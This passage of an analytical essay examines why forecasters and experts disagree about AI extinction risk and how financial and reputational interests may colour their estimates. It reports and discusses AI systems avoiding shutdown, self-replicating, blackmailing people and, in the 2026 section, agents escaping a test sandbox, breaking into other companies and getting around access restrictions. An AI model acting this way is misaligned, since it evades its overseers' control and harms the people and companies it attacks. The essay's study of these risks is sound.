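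The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

The size of the gap is not very informative, because the organisers chose people whose views were far apart. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety, paid for the study. Its staff recommended concerned participants, and the organisers then searched more widely for others. Specialists whom such a funder considers good advocates for taking AI risk seriously may be more worried than specialists in general, so 20 percent is not an estimate of what the field believes. The study is more useful as a test of whether a large disagreement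 can persist through a long discussion.

Forecasts also varied widely within each group. At the end, the concerned group's forecasts ranged from 2.4 to 55 percent and the sceptics' from 0.0001 to 2 percent. The sceptics' highest forecast was 20,000 times their lowest, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 170.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their results around four explanations, beginning with the one Alexander suggested. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read essays that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended and questioned specialists from organisations including the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

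In a final survey, both groups described the opposing case well. The sceptics knew that the concerned group worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want. They also knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would help AI systems achieve very different goals. The concerned group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard and distrusted theories without real examples.

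However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's view left out that group's important first point, that survival would require many things to go right. Four participants were also dissatisfied with the other group, and some thought it had misunderstood them. After 80 hours, lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, but people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

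### Looking for a crux

The groups might instead have expected different things to happen soon. If so, there should be a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how they would rate the risk by 2100 if it happened.

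Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged at least 4 percent until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release.

The best crux concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance and would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 to about 23 percent if it did not happen.

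Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with two participants, Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2 percent and would hardly change this whatever METR concluded. Yael put it at 22.9 percent, and would raise that to 30.5 percent if METR found these abilities and lower it to 19.4 percent if it did not. Their combined estimate of the chance that METR would find the abilities was about 22 percent. When the two outcomes are weighted by that estimate, the expected gap between Blake and Yael falls from 22.7 to about 21.7 percentage points. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, answering the question would remove 5.35 percent of the disagreement.

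Even this narrowing depends on averaging Blake's and Yael's beliefs. Yael gave METR a 31.5 percent chance of finding the abilities. Weighted by that probability, her possible future estimates average 22.9 percent, the same as her current estimate. This is true of anyone who reasons consistently, because a person who expected to become less worried on average should already be less worried. The gap shrinks in the calculation only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does.

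Even strong evidence might not produce agreement. Suppose an event occurs that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is otherwise. This likelihood ratio of 10 means that each group should multiply its odds of catastrophe by 10. The sceptics' final median of 0.12 percent, or odds of 1 to 832, would rise to about 1.2 percent. The concerned group's median of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, would rise to odds of 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. The gap between the groups would grow from about 20 to 70 percentage points, even though both had updated on the same event.

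Reassuring evidence of the same strength would leave the sceptics at 0.012 percent and the concerned group at 2.4 percent, much closer in percentage points. Raising the sceptics to 20 percent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, which would also raise the concerned group to 98 percent.

The participants also trusted different people to interpret that evidence. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction by AI at 5 percent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, and the median sceptic's would not change. People in Kahan's experiments chose their experts in a similar way, but Rosenberg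 and colleagues suggest a more reasonable motive. When someone whose judgement we trust changes their mind, it is a sign that they have seen something important.

The forecasts about these hypothetical futures were also unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37 percent if AI caused two deadly incidents of increasing size by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17 percent, lower than the group's estimate without any such incidents. Perhaps one person expected the incidents to frighten governments into acting, while another saw them as early signs of catastrophe. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

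### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups came much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

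Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make life miserable for most people. The last outcome required average well-being to fall below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

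(The sceptics' three periods add up to more than 30 percent because the median participant can be a different person in each row.)

Much of the agreement comes from asking about a wider range of harms rather than a longer period. For the period before 2100, the groups' estimates differ by less than a factor of five on this wider range and by well over a factor of a hundred on existential catastrophe. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4 percent against 2 percent, that people misusing AI would make life much worse this century. The groups differed most about an AI system intentionally causing extinction, to which the concerned group gave a 12 percent chance and the sceptics 0.02 percent.

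The groups may still disagree substantially about what to do. If the danger is spread over a thousand years, later generations will have more time and better tools to deal with it, so a government has different options than if the danger is most likely within decades. There is also no record of anyone forecasting accurately over a thousand years.

Some sceptics expected a long delay between the development of AI that can do most mental work and AI that holds power. They thought robots would develop more slowly than software and that a few important tasks would still need people. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group. The concerned group replied that an AI would not need robots if it could persuade, pay or blackmail people into acting for it.

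### Slow change or a more intelligent species

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the distant future usually fail. Because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, the sceptics wanted extraordinary evidence that it would disappear within a century. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Many large mammals died out, mostly without anyone planning it, because a more intelligent species had taken control of their environment. On this view, it would take extraordinary evidence to show that humans would keep control of the planet after building something much more intelligent than themselves.

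The sceptics also multiplied the chances of failure, while the concerned participants multiplied the chances of success. If five things must all go wrong before humanity dies out, and each has a 26 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.12 percent. If five things must all go right for humanity to survive, and each has just under a 96 percent chance, the risk is 20 percent. The probabilities for each step are invented, but they reproduce the two medians, and none of them looks extreme. The dispute is then about whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe or every safeguard has to fail, which more precise estimates of each step would not settle.

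Readers of the institute's summary had doubts about this explanation. One pointed out that the concerned group may trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, in which case it would have no general worldview about evidence and might be making an exception for a conclusion it already held. Another thought the difference followed from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to offer a theory, while someone who expects the usual can point to the past. The institute has proposed testing whether the same people trust such arguments in other debates. Until someone does this, "worldview" is better supported as a description of how the groups argued about AI than as an explanation of why they argued that way.

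### Tools and agents

In a survey published in 2025, Field looked for the same division among a larger number of specialists. He asked researchers, engineers and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

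The clusters overlapped more than their labels suggest. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. They could consistently do so if they thought the danger was real but smaller than others claimed.

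Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may result more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

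His data give this suggestion little support. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since someone already worried about AI has more reason to read about its dangers. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short articles, three warning about new technology and one on a less alarming AI topic, and found no clear difference in how much their views changed. This was a weak test, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached that stage. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject, and their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

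The sample was also unusual. Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, 111 (about 10 percent) answered, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Their average agreement with each of the nine statements is a whole number of sevenths, which implies that only seven of them answered. The contrast between safety researchers and everyone else is therefore much less certain than the contrast between the two clusters.

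Differences in training may have contributed to the division. Field cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, based on problems in existing systems, from a philosophical one, based on thought experiments about very advanced systems. Safety researchers in the survey knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine learning methods. Each group lacked some knowledge that the other considered essential, so ignorance is no better a reason to dismiss the sceptics than to dismiss the people who worry.

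### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, set out the tool view in detail in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They know the safety literature well, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their scepticism.

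Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method from the development of products that use it and from people's adoption of those products. Laboratories can improve AI models very quickly while hospitals, banks and factories change slowly. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar course, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or customers demand proof that a system is reliable.

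Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. However well an AI system performs, people decide which accounts, machines and decisions it controls. Companies can limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other hazardous systems. A business would not normally trust software with an important decision if it had failed at smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that a disaster is impossible, but they regard a takeover by a misaligned AI as speculative. They recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of harm, and oppose drastic measures designed for superintelligence.

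People who think the risk is high reject the assumption that humans will keep control of AI. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration argued that AI could speed up AI research, leaving little time to notice mistakes. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable system has the goals its makers intended, and a system with slightly wrong goals might resist shutdown because it could not achieve them once switched off. Companies competing for an enormous market would also be tempted to give their systems more freedom before proving them safe.

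Slow adoption is a good reason to expect that AI will take decades to transform medicine. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to be safe, because a system that copied itself or broke into other computers would not have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. The owners of many other capable AI systems might use them to stop it, but that would help only if those systems had similar abilities and did not share the same faults. Narayanan and Kapoor might therefore be right that AI will change the economy slowly but still underestimate the danger.

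Unlike both groups of forecasters, they also refuse to put a number on the risk. Their argument about reference classes in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies to the sceptics' 0.12 percent as much as to the concerned group's 20 percent, because both estimates depend on deciding which past cases AI resembles.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

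Both groups underestimated progress in AI, though, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
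| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts had given each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The same advances in language models helped with all four results, so they are far from independent. The combined ratio in the experts' favour is therefore probably much closer to the ratio for a single result than to the 65 to 1 or so that multiplying the four would give if they were independent. This is still some evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better.

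An unexpected gold medal in mathematics is weaker evidence about who is right on extinction, and is unlikely to settle that argument. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very powerful AI by 2100, and most disagreed with the concerned group about what it would do. Neither side thought the argument depended on mathematics. When participants considered whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would have risen only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned median would have fallen slightly.

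The sceptics' belief in slow change did well outside AI. Both groups expected green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to advance faster than they did. Across all 38 questions, assuming that nothing would change produced better forecasts than the individual forecasters made, as did extending the existing trend. Assuming slow change therefore worked well in general but poorly for AI between 2022 and 2025. People who think AI is an exception will see this as support, though those who consider it a normal technology can reply that scoring well on tests is different from having power.

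The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, so readers can't use short-term accuracy to choose between a low estimate and a high one. However, the comparison would miss a modest relationship, since it rests on 38 questions and only some of them concerned AI. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists by then. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

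### Did 2026 change anyone's mind?

The 2026 survey can be compared only roughly with the 2022 tournament, because the two groups of experts consisted of different people and the earlier one included specialists in existential risk. Experts in 2022 gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and those in 2026 gave 10 percent even if AI progress is rapid. The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for this question.

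Superforecasters gave a median 70 percent chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62 percent. So superforecasters seem to doubt that accidents will grow into a global catastrophe more than they doubt that accidents will happen. Some respondents expected early disasters to make governments act before anything worse occurred, as several sceptics had argued in 2023.

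Forecasters also interpreted the same events differently. The institute had asked when the American, British or European authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic, an AI company, had already voluntarily held back its Mythos model. Those who expected an early restriction took this decision as evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived. Some who expected a later one argued that governments have less need to step in if companies restrain themselves. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The survey therefore cannot show whether this or anything later in 2026 changed either group's forecasts.

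## What people gain from high and low estimates of AI risk

People on each side of the argument about AI risk often attribute the other side's estimates to money or status. Some sceptics think companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, while some worried researchers think companies play it down to keep selling them. Both groups can point to real interests, because almost everyone who knows enough about AI to estimate its risks would gain or lose depending on which estimates people accept.

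### Who gains from which answer

An AI company gains if people believe that AI is extremely powerful and that its own models are safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic also benefits from its reputation for caution. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of its recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Such a company has reasons to call AI in general dangerous and its own products safe, so its interests don't clearly favour either a high or a low estimate.

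Employees share these interests through their equity. According to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, many OpenAI and Anthropic employees are soon-to-be billionaires. They would lose money if a government halted development, but their shares might be worth most if AI becomes as powerful as the people who fear it expect.

Researchers who study catastrophic risk depend heavily on a few donors who think the risk is large. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) calculates that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million in grants for work on AI risks by December 2021, though some of it was for lesser risks than extinction. A researcher who concluded that the danger was negligible might struggle to get another grant. But some donors also profit from AI. *Follow the Power* (amuseonx), a newsletter hostile to AI safety groups, points out that Jaan Tallinn, who funds several of them, led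 a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, also took part.

Academics and authors have reputations to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, had already published *AI Snake Oil*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After publishing these books, none of the four could change their mind without people noticing. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 1 percent, left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to language models. He would gain if investors thought language models were a dead end, and that view also implies that language models are unlikely to take over the world.

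Firms that release open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, so evidence that such models are risky would threaten their whole business. The programmer Willison (2026) describes a July 2026 letter defending open models, which Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position. In it, Amodei warned that people could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said the company had never advocated banning open models. Anthropic sells access to its models and competes with free ones, so its position also suits its business.

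### A researcher who gave up his shares

People usually take a warning more seriously when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning.

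Coxon disclosed little that outsiders could check. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that competition would lead it to cut corners later. His most useful claim as an insider was that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" (quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, 2026). If he is right, company staff publish estimates lower than their real ones.

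Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He said this while still working at Anthropic. The company evidently tolerates such statements, so its staff may lose much less by making them than Coxon lost by resigning.

Critics saw a publicity campaign behind Coxon's post. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site Pirate Wires, which reported that a communications firm representing Yudkowsky was seeking interviews for Coxon the day after the post. Coxon had told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties, and he told the Washington Post that no organisation had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it. Publicists affect how many people hear a warning, and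 Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* (2026) notes that Pirate Wires did not show the warning was fabricated. Still, if Coxon's answer to Fox News was untrue, readers have some reason to trust him less on other matters.

Coxon's earlier beliefs matter more than his publicity in judging what his resignation shows. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to a movement alarmed about AI before he worked at either company. Goertzel is himself trying to build human-level AI, so he has a stake in the argument. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. If Coxon already thought AI might kill everyone, his resignation is good evidence that he was sincere but poor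 evidence that he saw something alarming inside the company. Anything he wrote about the risk before joining would help to establish what he already believed, and his correspondence with the communications firm would show when its work began.

### A letter that employers endorsed

Six weeks before Coxon's post, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the automation of AI research. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

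Signing the letter took much less sacrifice than resigning. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Amodei signed it, so many of the employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. Soares complained that the wording softened the danger. thezvi replied that it was vague on purpose, so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Because of that vagueness, a signature can't be converted into a probability.

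The share of staff who signed differed between companies. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, counted the names on the evening of 28 July and divided the totals by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. Working at Anthropic may make people more worried, or worried people may prefer to work there. Some may also have signed because their chief executive had. These rates are based on LinkedIn staff totals, which include salespeople and lawyers, and companies may employ them in different proportions.

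A sceptic could read the letter as an advertisement for how powerful the signatories' products are, or as a request for rules that would protect their employers. An anonymous survey would help test these readings, because nobody could impress an employer or the public by answering it. If support for a slowdown were as common in the survey as the public signatures suggest, publicity would be a poor explanation for the signatures. Researchers could also ask respondents about their shares in the leading companies, because if the aim is to protect those companies, support should be strongest among people with the most shares.

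### Would slowing down help the leader?

Amodei soon asked for more than the letter had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies during a test. He feared that a more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did.

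Critics replied that a slowdown would benefit Anthropic. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* (2026) traces this argument to the economist George Stigler, who thought that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A speed limit for everyone would help preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race.

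Regulation can also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) says that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That $200 million a year would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $400 million. Amodei wants the rules to apply to frontier companies, which would spare most small firms but could still burden one that was about to catch up. The arrangement also raises a problem familiar from the forensic experiments, since Anthropic would be paying its own evaluator.

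Amodei's shift toward asking for a slowdown could reflect the evidence, as he says, or his company's interest, as critics say. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI then, and a company that is behind has the most to lose from a freeze. By 2026, researchers could learn more from the models, and Anthropic was in front. Either motive would therefore have led him to start asking for a slowdown at about the same time.

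The proposal would not necessarily hurt Anthropic's business much either. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is sensible policy, because companies are more likely to accept limits that also bind their rivals. But his support for the plan is weaker evidence of his beliefs than a unilateral sacrifice would be.

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of the document companies must submit before selling shares. Investors can sue a company in this position for concealing serious risks, so it has a legal reason to disclose them. That could explain a warning, but not a request that the whole industry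 slow down.

Support from rivals complicates the regulatory-advantage argument. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk's AI company was not leading, so a rule that kept every company in its current position should have worried him. But NDTV describes him as a supplier of computing power to Anthropic, which gives him a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

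The steps Anthropic takes without its rivals are more informative. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said at the end of November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI, and that the delay could grow. He also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders could check this if the company published records of when each model was ready and when it went on sale. A better test would be whether Amodei still wanted every company to slow down if Anthropic fell behind, since a slowdown would then hurt his own company.

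### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 while competitors could continue theirs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. In August the company announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced another pause after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

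These decisions were costly, but OpenAI could have made them without believing that AI threatens humanity. A company whose software breaks into other businesses risks lawsuits and investigations, and carrying on unchanged would weaken its legal defence. Customers also don't want an agent that ignores their instructions. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI found its latest agents hard to control, but much weaker evidence of how likely it thinks extinction is.

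Internal records from the time would show whether staff discussed catastrophe or mainly liability. If OpenAI still withheld a model after fixing the fault that caused the pause, that would also be informative, because liability for that fault could no longer explain the delay.

### Reasons for refusing to slow down

Asianet Newsable reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed a broad slowdown and preferred safeguards that let development continue. Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which suggests that a company can hold back a risky product without an industry-wide agreement. Both men's companies would lose from a slowdown, because Nvidia sells AI chips and Meta was behind the two companies that Alberto (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says dominated the frontier. Those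 interests are as good a reason to check their arguments as Anthropic's lead is to check Amodei's.

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He was assuming that the rules would hurt the companies, whereas the regulatory-advantage argument depends on the rules helping them. Somebody who dismisses Amodei's proposal can't consistently make both objections about the same company and the same rule.

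Trump's other stated reason was that "whoever wins AI wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Both statements are about what the United States could lose by slowing down, and someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could agree with them. Suppose a slowdown would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 5 to 4 percent but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 to 30 percent. The slowdown would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe was more than ten times as bad as the Chinese lead. Two officials could accept all four probabilities and still disagree about how much worse the catastrophe would be.

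The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The American and Chinese objections are compatible because they concern different parts of his plan. Washington worried about his call for American companies to slow down, while Beijing worried about his call to keep restricting exports to China. The American government did not reject all oversight. According to Amodei, the accord the White House reached with AI companies in September recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

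### Is existential-risk research too uniform?

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp mainly criticise the shared values of people who study existential risk, though they also discuss money. When they published it, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines transhumanism (the view that it would be valuable for people to become more than human), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the total amount of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future should get overwhelming weight).

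Few people hold all these views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In the 2024 version of their paper, they add that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that a disproportionate share of its funding comes from millionaires and billionaires.

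An expert's values can affect their estimate by changing which outcomes they count as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's influential definition of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would then count as a catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. An expert who uses this definition should give a higher probability than one who counts only extinction, even if both expect the same events. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are best.

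Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that nobody needs longtermism to worry about a disaster that might kill everyone alive, because people who expect AI to kill them within decades have an ordinary reason to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp accept that other moral theories give reasons to avoid extinction, but deny that those theories support everything the field recommends. Alexander's argument is good support for the claim that extinction matters, but weaker support for the claim that it matters more than almost everything else.

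Another possible reply is that shared values don't show that the field's probabilities are wrong. Cremer and Kemp largely concede this when they say that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Their criticism does weaken the evidence from agreement. If a hundred researchers learned from the same few books and apply to the same donors, their matching estimates are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. Surveys of AI researchers in general provide more independent evidence, because most respondents do not work in existential-risk research, and their median estimate was still 5 percent.

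It is also unclear whether a more democratic process would improve the estimates, since college graduates' answers about extinction depended heavily on the format of the question. The case for public participation is stronger in decisions about which risks are worth taking, and Cremer and Kemp put much of their emphasis on these decisions.

Cremer and Kemp also stood to gain, since a more diverse field would have more room for work like theirs. But they were criticising people who funded their institutes. Open Philanthropy had given Cremer's institute more than $14 million, and Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's. The 2024 version is a chapter in a book about existential risk, so the field has at least published their criticism.

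### What researchers have measured

The evidence about affiliation and AI risk estimates is thin. Experiments have randomly assigned forensic experts to clients, but no comparable experiment exists for AI. Field's survey included too few safety researchers to compare them reliably with academics and people in industry. Far more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", but a signature shows support for a policy rather than an estimate of risk.

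In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 30 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in general in 2023. Part of the gap must come from the question, which also covered losses of potential far less severe than extinction. The respondents had also chosen to work on the problem, which few people would do if they thought it wasn't real.

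Selection is just as hard to rule out at the companies. Amodei has said that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, which is direct evidence that some of its staff cared about safety before they arrived. Selection could explain the whole difference in signing rates between Anthropic and OpenAI. It could also hide an opposite effect of money, if people arrived very worried and became less worried as their shares gained value.

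Researchers could separate these effects by asking people for their estimates when they receive a job offer and again a year later, including people who turned the offer down. They could also compare employees' estimates just before and just after their first shares vest. Anthropic's employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, according to Coxon. They learn little about AI on the day the shares vest, so if their average estimate changed sharply then, money would be a likely cause, provided that the researchers also counted people who had left just before.

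## How much an expert's motives should count against an estimate

Almost every expert on a global risk has something to gain from the answer, so a reader who dismissed everyone with an interest would have hardly anyone left to consult. But ignoring experts' interests altogether would have led readers to believe the tobacco industry's reviews of passive smoking.

### From motive to doubt

The argument that a motive discredits an estimate has four premises:

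1. The expert gains if others accept her estimate.
2. People who gain from a conclusion are more likely to reach it, whether or not it is true.
3. She would therefore have given the same estimate even if it were false.
4. An estimate that she would have given either way is no evidence.

If all four hold, a reader should disregard the estimate. The first can be hard to establish, since an AI company, for instance, may gain from both alarm and reassurance. The second has good support, because forensic experts' scores shifted toward whichever side they thought had hired them. But the third doesn't follow from the second. Those scores shifted by about three points out of 40, so they could still have depended heavily on the offender's file.

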